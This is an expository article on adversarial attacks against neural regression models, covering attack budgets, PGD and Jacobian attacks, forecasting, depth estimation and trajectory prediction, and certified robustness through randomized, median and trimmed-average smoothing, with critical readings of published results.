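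A random start makes it easy to exceed the budget by accident. *PINNs Failure Region Localization and Refinement through White-box Adversarial Attack* (2023) applies PGD to networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. The algorithm, as printed, shifts each input randomly by up to ε and then limits only the total movement after that shift to ε, so the final point can be up to 2ε from the original. That does little harm when the aim is to find regions where a network is inaccurate, but it would invalidate a robustness test, where Π must always limit the distance from the clean input.

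The steps also have to be long enough to use the budget. After a random start, an input value may need to move 2ε from one edge to the other, so the number of steps times α should be at least 2ε. Nguyen and Raff took ten steps of 0.025 within a budget of 0.1, which is enough. If the worst point lies inside the budget, steps that are too long can make the search jump back and forth across it. *WITCHcraft* (2019) avoids this by drawing a random step size for each input value. Shrinking α during the run is a simpler remedy.

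A tester comparing attacks must also give them the same budget. Yu and colleagues gave their one-step attack a budget of 0.1 on tabular data and 1/255 on images, but gave five-step PGD a budget of 0.3, so the higher errors under PGD don't show that the extra steps helped. On rotated digits, switching to PGD with a budget 76 times larger raised their own model's RMSE only from 5.02 to 6.54. Unless the two budgets refer to different pixel scales, PGD probably fell well short of the worst case in five steps.

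To check convergence, the tester can double the number of steps and add restarts until the highest and lowest outputs stop changing. The tester can also spot some failed searches without more runs. The worst attacked error can't be smaller than the clean error, because δ = 0 is within the budget, and a multi-step attack shouldn't do worse than a one-step attack with the same budget.

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) report figures that fail both checks. They attacked networks that predict wine quality, using an L2 budget of 2. The undefended network's RMSE was 0.75 on clean inputs, 15.32 under a one-step attack and 15.19 under 50-step PGD. PGD+, which uses 25 steps for ordinary PGD and 25 to make the model uncertain, raised the RMSE to 22.47, so 50-step PGD had missed much larger errors. Against one of the defences, the one-step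 attack lowered the RMSE from 1.11 to 1.07, slightly improving the predictions on average.

### An attack built from the Jacobian

Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, designed an attack that needs no repeated steps. It uses the Jacobian, J(x), a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. Near the clean input, the attack treats the network as linear:

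f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

It then finds the perturbation that makes J(x)δ as large as the budget permits. For a model with one output, the Jacobian is simply the gradient, and the answer depends on the norm:

- L-infinity: change every input by ε, following the sign of its derivative.
- L2: move a distance ε along the gradient.
- L1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes: spend the whole budget on the input with the largest derivative.

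Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) had already derived closed-form attacks for classification and regression from a similar linear approximation.

In a linear approximation, δ and −δ move the output equally far, so Gupta and colleagues run the real network on both and keep whichever gives the larger error. This takes little extra computation and fixes the wrong-direction problem in the ReLU example, where it would find the error of 4. It can still miss a worst case that the gradient at the clean input doesn't point to. Gupta and colleagues also tried refining the perturbation with further gradient steps, but saw only a marginal improvement.

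They tested the attack on four tabular tasks. The flight-time model came from industry and was trained on 2.2 million examples. The noise column below shows results for the most damaging of three kinds of random noise with the same budget.

| Predicted quantity | L2 budget | Mean absolute error, clean | With random noise | Under the Jacobian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.0069 | 0.0142 |
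| Red wine quality | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Abalone age | 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 |
| Flight time | 0.2 | 0.0092 | 0.0107 | 0.0325 |

Random noise is a weak opponent, so these results don't show how the attack compares with a well-run PGD search.

A tester can also restrict the attack to some of the inputs, for example to leave categories such as the airline unchanged. The tester has to set this restriction before calculating the attack, because deleting unwanted changes afterwards leaves part of the budget unused. On the wine data with a budget of 0.1, attacking 8 of the 11 inputs moved the output by 0.13 on average, while attacking all 11 moved it by only 0.12. Allowing changes to more inputs can't reduce the true worst case, so the attack on all 11 must have missed larger deviations.

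Gupta and colleagues also trained networks with a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input. On the wine data, this cut the average deviation from 0.12 to 0.017. They don't report the clean error of these networks, so the limit may have made them less accurate.

### Aiming for a chosen shift

The two attacks on brain-signal models in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* try to raise the output by a chosen amount t, using the loss

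max( f(x) + t − f(x′), 0 )

The attacker minimizes this loss, which equals t at the clean input x and reaches zero once the output has risen by t. Its gradient at x is −∇f(x), so the search has a direction from the start.

IFGSM-R, the simpler attack, takes 25 steps of 0.001 within an L-infinity budget. The researchers tried budgets up to 0.03, although 25 steps of that size can't change any input value by much more than 0.025. CW-R, which is slower, minimises the L2 length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the loss above. It adjusts c by repeated halving to find the smallest perturbation that still works.

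The experiments tested a linear model and a small neural network on each of two tasks, predicting the drowsiness of 15 drivers and the reaction times of 17 people. At t = 0.2, both attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of inputs in every setting. Random noise with a similar or greater L2 length never succeeded and left the RMSE unchanged to four decimal places.

For people outside its training data, the drowsiness network's average output was 0.237. The CW-R attack raised this to 0.437, almost exactly the intended shift, with perturbations of average length 0.40. The IFGSM-R attack overshot to 0.497 and used perturbations of length 1.34. Comparing lengths favours CW-R, because it minimises length directly. Perturbations built on one model also shifted the other model's predictions, though by less, so an attacker may not need access to the target model.

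If the attacker wants the model to output a specific value G, a suitable loss to minimize is the squared distance (f(x′) − G)². Its gradient is also zero at one point, but only when the prediction has reached G. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* applies this loss to models whose prediction is an average over many random draws. The gradient is then the product of the average difference from the target and the average slope of the prediction. The attack estimates each average from a separate set of draws, because using the same set for both would bias the gradient estimate.

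Targeted attacks also work on images. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked three driving models that predict steering and acceleration from camera images. For each video, they chose the direction of the error in advance and built one perturbation to add to every frame. They adjusted the weights of the steering and acceleration losses at each step to stop one output from dominating the search. The average steering deviations were 29.2°, 25.6° and 3.54° for the three models. They used recorded videos, so the results don't show what a moving car would do. The paper appeared in April 2026, but its manuscript number dates from 2023, so the results may not apply to current driving systems.

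### Nguyen and Raff's results

Nguyen and Raff (2018) show how much a summary of a regression test can leave out. They used five data sets, which gave six targets because the ship data has two. Each network had one hidden layer, and they retrained it six times from different random weights.

Their defence is a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss. It rests on the idea that attacks exploit numerical instability, meaning that a small change in the input causes an unreasonably large change in the output. For each training input, the method draws 100 random points nearby and penalises the squared difference between the model's output there and at the training input:

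penalty = λ · average of (f(x) − f(x + Δ))², counting only cases where |f(x) − f(x + Δ)| > |y − y′|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and y′ is the recorded value of the nearest other training example. If two similar houses have very different prices, the model's output can vary by that much between them without a penalty. The distance to the nearest example also limits how far away the random points can be.

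The table gives mean squared error before and after a ten-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

| Target | Undefended | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 → 48.9 | 14.8 → 25.0 |
| Murders per community (Crime) | 1,840 → 2,010 | 252 → 287 |
| Position of a CT slice | 94 → 522 | 145 → 321 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 → 0.322 | 0.062 → 0.251 |
| Compressor wear | 0.00034 → 0.0173 | 0.00031 → 0.0118 |
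| Turbine wear | 0.00014 → 0.0132 | 0.00016 → 0.0127 |

The regulariser helped most clearly on the Boston data, where it cut the RMSE under attack from about $7,000 to $5,000 (the data lists prices in thousands of dollars) with almost no change in clean error. On the CT data it reduced the attacked error but raised the clean error by about 50%. On turbine wear its benefit was smaller than the variation between retrainings.

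On Crime, the defended model looks more robust if we compare absolute increases in error, but the undefended model looks more robust if we compare percentages. The attack added 35 (14%) to the defended model's error and 170 (9%) to the undefended model's. Neither comparison isolates sensitivity, because the rise in squared error depends partly on how wrong a model already was, as the linear formula from Ribeiro and Schön shows, and a large clean error makes any increase look small as a percentage.

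Most of the defence's advantage on Crime existed before the attack, which readers can see only if a report gives both clean and attacked error. Nguyen and Raff also trained a network with the Pseudo-Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight than squared error does and does not use perturbed inputs. The attack raised its error from 295 to 354, close to the defended model's. Better handling of a few extreme communities probably explains much of the improvement.

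The mean squared error also doesn't show which inputs are vulnerable. Nguyen and Raff plotted the errors under attack and found that the regulariser reduced the largest ones and, except on the malware data, moved most of the others close to zero. On the CT data, every model had a spike in error for slices at a position of about 27, which a hospital would want to know about.

Their attacks probably understate the worst case. Both started at the clean input and maximised squared error, so they initially pushed each prediction further in the direction of its existing error. On the undefended Boston model, FGSM gave 48.3 and PGD 48.9. The close agreement isn't good evidence of convergence, because both could have missed the same larger errors in the opposite direction. On the malware data, a different defence that penalises large gradients had an error of 0.169 under FGSM but only 0.157 under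 PGD, so the longer search failed to find the worst case.

### Newer defences on tabular data

Arce and colleagues made a more recent comparison, with a stronger attack and a larger budget. Their budget allows an L2 length of 2, whereas Nguyen and Raff's L-infinity budget of 0.1 would allow at most 0.33 on the 11 wine inputs. The table shows RMSE for wine quality and for the energy needs of buildings.

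| Model | Wine: clean | PGD | PGD+ | Energy: clean | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| Trained on one-step attacks | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
| Trained on a random mix of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
| Trained against a learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |
| Input purification | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 3.17 |

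The wine scores run from 0 to 10, so an RMSE above 15 means many attacked predictions were impossible values. A simple range check would catch those, but the defended models' smaller errors would be harder to spot.

Training on a varied set of attacks worked much better than training on one-step attacks alone and did not raise the clean error. However, the varied set included PGD and PGD+, the same attacks used in the test. The model trained against a learned attacker, a second network that generates the perturbations, was not trained on either attack but still did best on the wine data under both.

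Purification estimates the original input from the perturbed one before making a prediction. On the energy data, it ranks behind mixed training under PGD but ahead of it under PGD+. Its error hardly changes under any attack, which could mean it is robust or that the attacks failed to find a useful gradient through the purification step. On the wine data, its error under attack drops below its clean error, which makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

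## Testing forecasts, depth maps and predicted paths

Many regression models output a list of numbers instead of one. A wind-power forecast may give a value for each of the next eight hours, and a depth map gives a distance for every pixel of a photograph. Testers usually reduce all the errors to one average, but very different failures can have the same average. Each of these eight-hour forecasts has a mean absolute error of 1:

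| Errors over the eight hours | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Error in the eight-hour total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in every hour | 1 | 1 | +8 |
| +1 and −1 in alternate hours | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +8 in one hour, 0 in the others | 1 | 2.83 | +8 |

A company buying electricity for the whole period would hardly notice the second failure, while a grid operator might have to start a power station because of the third. RMSE is higher when the error is concentrated in one place, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two rows. Neither average shows whether the errors form a false pattern, such as a rise in wind power that an attacker could trade on.

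The search for the worst case also changes. With one output, the tester can simply raise it and lower it. With several, the perturbation that moves one output most may leave another unchanged, so the choice of loss determines which failure the attack looks for. For a linear forecaster, which multiplies its input u by a matrix H, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, give the exact worst case for an L2 budget of 1:

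max ‖H(u + δ) − Hu‖₂ = σ_max(H)

The largest singular value, σ_max(H), is the most that H can stretch any input of length 1, and the worst perturbation points in the direction of that greatest stretch. This perturbation maximises the total squared deviation over the whole forecast, so a tester who cares about one critical hour needs to search separately for the perturbation that most affects that hour. Anand and Pappas also show that if a model feeds its predictions back into itself and this loop is unstable, their bound on the deviation grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, which is a good reason to report errors for each hour ahead as well as the average.

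### Scoring a push towards a false pattern

For attacks that aim at a chosen pattern, Heinrich and colleagues designed a score with two parts. The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) measures lost accuracy, and the Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) measures how much closer the forecast came to the attacker's target:

- PRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE(attacked, truth) / RMSE(clean, truth)), 1 )
- DRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE(clean, target) / RMSE(attacked, target)), 1 )

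Both scores run from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. An attack that doubles the error gives a PRS of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and an attack that halves the distance to the target gives the same value for the DRS. For a semi-targeted attack, the DRS uses only how far the forecast lies outside the attacker's limits.

The Total Adversarial Robustness Score combines the two:

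TARS = (1 + β²) · PRS · DRS / (β² · PRS + DRS)

A β above 1 gives the DRS more weight. At β = 1 the formula is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either is low.

Heinrich and colleagues applied the score to two kinds of eight-hour forecasting model. A recurrent network predicts the output of a single wind farm from wind-speed forecasts for its site, and a convolutional network predicts wind power output for all of Germany from weather maps. They ran PGD with a budget of about 0.5 metres per second for each wind speed, on models trained normally and on models trained with attacked inputs (adversarial training).

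| Model and training | Clean RMSE, % of capacity | RMSE under untargeted PGD | PRS, untargeted | TARS, semi-targeted | TARS, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single farm, ordinary | 12.90 | 15.30 | 0.79 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Single farm, adversarial | 13.24 | 14.99 | 0.84 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24 | 46.18 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22 | 7.77 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.69–0.79 |

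On a common type of turbine, a real change in wind as large as the attack budget allows should never alter the output by more than 10% of capacity. Most of the German model's 41-point rise in error is therefore a fault in the model, but the single-farm model's 2.4-point rise could largely be a correct response to different wind. In one example, the attack came close to its target only at 20 times the normal budget, and the perturbed wind speeds then had much the same shape as the false forecast.

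Heinrich and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the number of inputs. The German model takes 42,500 wind speeds to predict one hour, while the single-farm model uses eight for its whole forecast. This fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes add up.

The two parts of the score can differ. When the attacker tried to keep the German forecast below 25% of capacity, the ordinary model's DRS was 0.59 but its PRS was only 0.12, so the attack did great damage but often missed its goal. Part of that DRS probably comes from forecasts that were already within the attacker's limits, which automatically score 1. German wind output is often that low.

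The PRS can mislead because it measures relative change. An error that rises from 0.5% to 2% of capacity scores 0.05, and so does one that rises from 10% to 40%. The cap at 1 also prevents forecasts that improve from offsetting those that get worse. Random noise lowered the German model's average RMSE from 5.24% to 5.22%, but the model's PRS was still 0.93. A report should give the errors themselves next to the scores.

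Measuring only the distance to the target is worse. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with a target equal to the true future plus 10% of its size. On one set of readings from electricity transformers, the attack reduced the mean absolute distance between a forecaster's output and the target from 0.358 to 0.198. But on normalised data like theirs, such a target is probably within about 0.1 of the truth, which would be much closer than the clean forecast was. The attack may well have made the forecasts more accurate, and the PRS would have shown that.

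### One signal, many windows

A forecasting model that runs every hour reads a sliding window of recent values, such as the last 96, so each value appears in up to 96 successive windows. If the tester attacks each window separately, the attack may raise the noon value in one window and lower it in the next. Someone tampering with a meter can't do that, because the meter records one value for noon and later forecasts reuse it.

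Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore require a single perturbation for each reading, identical in every window that contains it and no larger than 10% of the reading. Their attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that share a reading before deciding which way to move it. They compared it with earlier attacks on TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, using road-traffic data:

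| Attack on TimesNet | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Gradient attacks on each window separately | 60–105% |
| The same attacks, keeping one window's value at random for each reading | 1–4% |
| Attack designed to be consistent | 15.5% |

Most of the apparent vulnerability came from perturbations that no single tampered signal could contain. But the middle row understates the model's vulnerability, because it mixes values from attacks that were not designed to work together. The consistent attack still did harm on electricity-consumption data, where it raised the error of four models by 15% to 56%.

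PGD was the weakest gradient attack on separate windows, at 60%, while a single FGSM step reached 86%. PGD probably did worse because its ten steps were too short to cross the perturbation budget from a random start.

Even the consistent attack assumes more knowledge than a live attacker has. To choose the change at noon, it uses windows that end hours later and the true values that follow them, both of which a live attacker would have to guess. But an attacker who controls the data feed and can rewrite the whole window before each forecast doesn't need to keep the changes consistent between windows, though anyone who compared successive windows would notice them.

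### Scoring only the attacked steps

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who tampers in real time with fewer than 10% of time steps. Their forecaster predicts the next reading in minute-by-minute records of household electricity use, along with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a set probability. The attacker tampers when that interval is among the widest of recent ones.

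The attack reportedly increases prediction error by up to 2.42 times relative to another attack, which tampers with a similar share of steps without using the interval. This figure does not compare attacked forecasts with clean ones, and the RMSE covers only the attacked steps.

The attack probably chooses steps where the forecast was already poor. The paper treats a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but it also explains that intervals widen when demand is volatile and the forecast is less certain.

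A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the clean RMSE is 0.20 on the tenth of steps with the widest intervals and 0.05 on the rest, or 0.079 overall. An "attack" that changed nothing would have an RMSE of 0.20 if it selected the wide-interval steps, and would look about 2.5 times as damaging as if it had selected steps at random.

The published results fit this explanation. On one household's data, an iterative attack on the selected steps gave an RMSE of 0.280 with the smallest budget and 0.310 with a budget three times as large. The comparison attack's RMSE rose from 0.129 to 0.287, so the ratio of the first attack's RMSE to the second's fell from 2.17 to 1.08. The error from the attack on the selected steps was large even with the smallest budget and barely grew, so it was probably there before the attack.

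Scoring only the attacked steps is reasonable if the report also gives the clean error on those steps. It should also give the error over the whole stream. If the attack in the example raised the RMSE on its chosen steps from 0.20 to 0.28, the overall RMSE would rise only from 0.079 to 0.100.

### When the attacker has to avoid an alarm

Anand and Pappas replaced the usual limit on the size of the perturbation with a detector. Their attacker can change the input by any amount as long as the detector does not raise an alarm. In one version, the detector raises an alarm when the length of the forecast's error vector, ‖ŷ − y‖₂, exceeds a threshold.

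The model tested was Spacetime, a state-space model, which carries a hidden state forward in time using mostly linear equations. It read 84 past values and predicted the next 12. The PGD attack starts at the clean input, takes fixed-length steps along the gradient, and stops before a step that would set off the alarm.

Their other attack doesn't use the model at all. It relies on the forecaster being roughly proportional, so that multiplying the recent readings by a constant multiplies the forecast by about the same constant. For an accurate forecaster, the attacker can then work out how far to scale the input:

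scaling factor ≈ 1 ± c / ‖y‖₂

Here y is the list of true future values, and c is the alarm threshold minus a small margin. The attacker needs to know both, so this "model-free" attack still requires inside knowledge.

| Data | Clean mean absolute error | Under PGD | Under the model-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
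| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

On the traffic data, the attack that didn't use the model did almost four times as much damage as PGD. Both attacks were subject to the same alarm threshold, but Anand and Pappas don't report matching their perturbation sizes, which may have been very different. If typical traffic readings were 0.05, the formula would multiply them by nearly seven. A simple range check on the input might catch that, so a budget based on an alarm threshold is realistic only if the detector is.

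The detector's shared threshold was 1 for the traffic data, which limits a 12-value error vector to a Euclidean length of 1 and a mean absolute error of 1/√12, or about 0.289. The model-free attack reached 90% of that limit, but PGD reached only 24%. On river flow, PGD's error was below the clean error, which suggests that its search failed, if both figures cover the same inputs.

An attacker with full access to the model can also multiply the input by a constant, so the white-box worst case on the traffic data is at least 0.261. The result therefore doesn't show that attackers do better without access. A tester who relied on this PGD run would have missed most of that damage. Step size probably explains part of the gap. On electricity data, the model-free attack did about as much damage as PGD with small and moderate steps.

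Feng and colleagues also found PGD relatively weak when all the attacks had the same perturbation limit. On the transformer readings, PGD brought the forecast to within 0.262 of the target, while an attack using the Adam optimiser got within 0.210, even without their frequency-based addition. Testers should try several step sizes, a second optimiser and a few crude attacks, such as scaling or shifting the whole window, and keep the largest error.

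On the traffic data, adversarial training cut the error under PGD by only about 5% and raised the clean error by about 6%.

### Depth and motion in images

Models that estimate depth or motion output a number or two for every pixel. Optical flow is the movement of each pixel between two video frames, u horizontally and v vertically. Stereo matching finds the disparity, which is how far a point shifts sideways between the left and right cameras. Depth then equals focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by disparity. An asterisk marks the true value in these common measures, and each average runs over pixels:

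- End-point error (EPE), for flow: average of √((u − u*)² + (v − v*)²)
- Absolute relative error (AbsRel), for depth: average of |d − d*| / d*
- Squared relative error (SqRel), for depth: average of (d − d*)² / d*
- RMSE-log, for depth: RMSE computed on the logarithms of d and d*
- D1, for stereo: share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%

The same disparity error produces a larger depth error for a more distant object. Suppose the focal length in pixels times the distance between the cameras in metres is 400. A disparity of 40 pixels then corresponds to a depth of 10 metres, and underestimating it by 3 pixels gives 10.8 metres. At a disparity of 8 pixels, the same error changes the depth estimate from 50 metres to 80.

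In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a depth model on indoor photographs using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They also tested a defence that makes many copies of the image, each shifted differently by a few pixels, then realigns the network's internal features for these copies and averages them.

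| Depth model (ViT-B/14) | RMSE | AbsRel | SqRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.396 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Attacked | 0.645 | 0.168 | 0.383 |
| Attacked, with the defence | 0.564 | 0.155 | 0.163 |

The attack raised RMSE by 63% but made SqRel more than six times as large. If the errors had grown evenly at all depths, SqRel would have become only about 2.7 times as large, matching the increase in squared RMSE. The attack therefore seems to have caused large errors on nearby surfaces, or on a few photographs if RMSE was calculated for each image and then averaged. The defence reversed 68% of the increase in SqRel but only 19% of the increase in AbsRel, so it mostly removed the largest errors.

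The same problem is more serious in their stereo results. Under PGD with a budget of 0.005, the defence cut the mean disparity error by 72%, from 64.0 to 18.0 pixels. But D1, the percentage of pixels whose disparity counts as wrong, fell only from 85% to 71%, so most of the disparity map was still wrong.

An attack can also cause errors mainly in one region. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, placed a patch in driving scenes and calculated D1 only for the pixels inside it. Their default patch covers about 9% of the image, so getting every pixel in it wrong would raise D1 over the whole image by at most about 9 percentage points. Measuring only the patch makes sense when it could hide an obstacle, but as with the household forecasts, the reader also needs the error for the same region without the attack.

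A printed patch must appear at matching positions in both camera views, just as a perturbation must be consistent across overlapping windows. Under this constraint, Liu and colleagues found that patches made by adjusting pixels along the gradient transferred poorly between nine stereo models. Patches that attacked the final disparity step transferred poorly in all 72 pairings. A gradient-free search through about 44,000 simple visual patterns found patches that transferred better, just as the search over scaled traffic readings found weaknesses that a gradient search had missed.

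### Predicted paths of road users

Self-driving cars use models that predict other road users' paths from their recent positions. The usual measure of error is average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the forecast period. One weakness is that it counts a metre of error along a lane the same as a metre across it, into oncoming traffic.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested an attack in which another driver slightly alters their own path to mislead the model. The attack changes the vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration, so the altered path remains drivable. Some earlier tests compared the model's prediction with a future path that the vehicle might not have been able to reach from its altered one.

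The defence, randomized smoothing, averages the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the observed path. The researchers added noise to the positions or the control inputs, either only at prediction time or also during training. The table shows errors in metres for Trajectron++, a widely used model, at German roundabouts. The attack could shift the observed path by at most 0.25 metres, and the noise level σ was also 0.25 metres.

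| Smoothing | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 |
| Positions, prediction only | 0.341 | 1.405 |
| Controls, prediction only | 0.533 | 2.822 |
| Positions, training too | 0.300 | 1.171 |
| Controls, training too | 0.376 | 0.487 |

The best protection cut the error under attack by 90% but more than tripled the error without an attack. This model's loss of accuracy at roundabouts, which the paper's discussion acknowledges, contradicts the abstract's statement that smoothing doesn't compromise accuracy when there is no attack. The noise level also matters, since with control noise of 1 metre, added only at prediction time, the error under attack rose to 10.6 metres, about twice the error with no defence.

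No setting worked best for both models. ADAPT, the other predictor, had an error of 0.537 metres on clean roundabout data and 0.655 metres under attack. Adding control noise at prediction time lowered these errors to 0.494 and 0.541 metres, while adding position noise raised both above 1.5 metres.

Averaging can also produce a path that the model never predicted. If half the noisy copies lead the model to predict that a car will wait at a roundabout and the other half that it will pull out, the average path has the car creeping halfway into the roundabout. The displacement error might be moderate, but the prediction would be useless for planning.

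The paper doesn't state whether the attacker optimised against the smoothed model or reused perturbations built for the undefended one. If the attacker reused them, an attack that averaged gradients over the noise would probably do more damage than the table shows. The researchers measured errors under particular attacks and left for future work whether smoothing can provide useful provable limits on how far a predicted path can move.

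## Proving a limit on how far a numerical prediction can move

A proof of robustness for a regression model gives each input a certified radius, R, such that no perturbation of length R or less can move the prediction by more than the tolerance τ. If R is at least the budget ε, no attack within the budget can succeed.

### Models that a tester can bound directly

For some models, a tester can work out the limit from the model's equations. If the output changes by at most L per unit of input change, then a tolerance of τ gives a radius of R = τ/L. For the linear model 3a − 2b + c and an L2 budget, L is √14, so a tolerance of 1 gives a radius of 0.27. The same rule holds for neural networks, but for large ones the smallest L that a tester can prove is usually far too high to be useful.

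VeriGB, a tool by Einziger and colleagues, expresses a boosted-tree model as logical formulas. Each leaf of a decision tree has a fixed output, and an input reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path there, such as "floor area below 90". VeriGB encodes these conditions and adds the requirement that a perturbation within the budget moves the sum of the trees' outputs too far. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then looks for such a perturbation. When the solver finishes, it either proves that the model is robust at that input or returns a perturbation that is a successful attack. It may not finish, because the number of leaf combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

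The mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. Patanè and colleagues bound those similarities over the whole region of allowed perturbations, which gives a range that must contain the mean. They then split the region and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. With enough splits, the range gets as close to the true extremes as the tester wants.

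### Why a vote doesn't work for numbers

Randomized smoothing is the main method that scales to large networks. It uses only the network's outputs and, as Schumann and colleagues note, requires no retraining.

To smooth a classifier, one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes the most common label. With two classes, the result of Cohen and colleagues is that no perturbation with an L2 length below

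R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here p is the winner's share of the votes, Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that conversion. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, R is 0.64.

The proof relies on a fact about Gaussian noise. Suppose noisy copies of the clean input produce a certain kind of output with probability p. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, that probability can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.25 can reduce a 90% probability to 78%, but no further.

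This fact also applies to regression, but majority voting doesn't. The model gives slightly different numbers for the noisy copies, so no single output gets a majority. One extreme output can move the average, the obvious substitute, by any amount. If the model outputs 10 for nine copies and 1,000 for the tenth, the average is 109.

An average can be certified if the outputs lie between known limits, but *Detection as Regression* (2020) describes such bounds as fairly weak. For example, if the outputs run from 0 to 100 and average 50, moving the input by half of σ could raise the average to 69, because the proof has to cover a model whose every output is either 0 or 100.

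### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* replaces the average with the median. The work concerns object detectors, which predict the coordinates of a box around each object. Because an attacker can change the share of outputs below any given value only so far, the median for the attacked input must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the clean input:

percentile Φ(−r/σ) ≤ median at x + δ ≤ percentile Φ(r/σ), for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r

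With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. A tester can run the model on 1,000 noisy copies and sort the outputs. Under attack, the median will stay between about the 309th and 691st values. The tester should widen this interval a little to allow for sampling error. The interval may extend further on one side of the clean median than the other. If both ends are within τ of the clean median, r is a certified radius.

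The method works even if the outputs have no known limits. When the output is a single number, the median is always a value the network could output for some noisy copy of the input, whereas an average may be a value it could not output, such as one that makes a car creep halfway into a roundabout.

*Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies the median to models that score image quality, and *FS-IQA* (2025) uses the same theory to give each score a lower and an upper limit. Heavy noise makes all of these models less accurate. According to *Stochastic BIQA*, object detection improved when a denoising network cleaned each copy before the detector processed it.

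### Acceptance regions and trimmed averages

*RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) turns regression into a yes-or-no question. The user chooses a region of acceptable outputs, such as all values within τ of a reference value, and a probability P. The model passes if its output is in the region with probability at least P, whatever perturbation the attacker chooses within the radius.

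Their basic certificate covers the ordinary network run once on a noisy copy of the input. If the output for a clean input plus noise is acceptable with probability p, the radius is

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and P = 0.8, R is 0.74. If p is below P, noise alone causes too many failures, so the formula gives a negative radius and there is no certificate. At P = 0.5, the formula reduces to the one for classifiers. For a model with several outputs, the certified radius is the smallest of the outputs' separate radii.

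The reference value can be the recorded value y, in which case the region around it limits the error under attack. It can also be the unsmoothed network's clean prediction f(x), in which case the region limits only how far the prediction under attack can be from f(x).

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues also derived certificates for the average output over many noisy copies of the input, assuming known limits on the output. One version needs an unlimited number of copies and assumes that the acceptable outputs average close to f(x). The other works with a finite number but widens the acceptable region. They tested it on a model that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. Single outputs had to be within 5 metres of the reference value, but the average could be up to 15 metres away. Averaging reduced the error, but the certified radii were smaller than for a single noisy run.

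A trimmed average is less sensitive to extreme outputs than an ordinary average. Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, sort the model's outputs for n noisy copies of the input, discard a share α from each end and average the rest. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary average, and values close to one half give the median.

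In the worst case, all the unacceptable outputs lie on the same side. Trimming removes them all if there are no more than αn of them, and the remaining outputs then have an acceptable average. If each output is acceptable with probability q, then

P(trimmed average is acceptable) ≥ P(at most αn of the n outputs are unacceptable)

The right-hand side is a binomial probability. With 50 copies and q = 0.9, it is 94% for α = 0.15 and 99% for α = 0.2. With no trimming, all 50 outputs would have to be acceptable, which has a probability of 0.5%.

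The radius formula stays the same, except that q, the value needed to reach P after trimming, replaces P. If σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and the user requires P = 0.99, the radius is zero with a single noisy run. It rises to about 0.52 with 50 runs and α = 0.2, because q = 0.9 is then enough.

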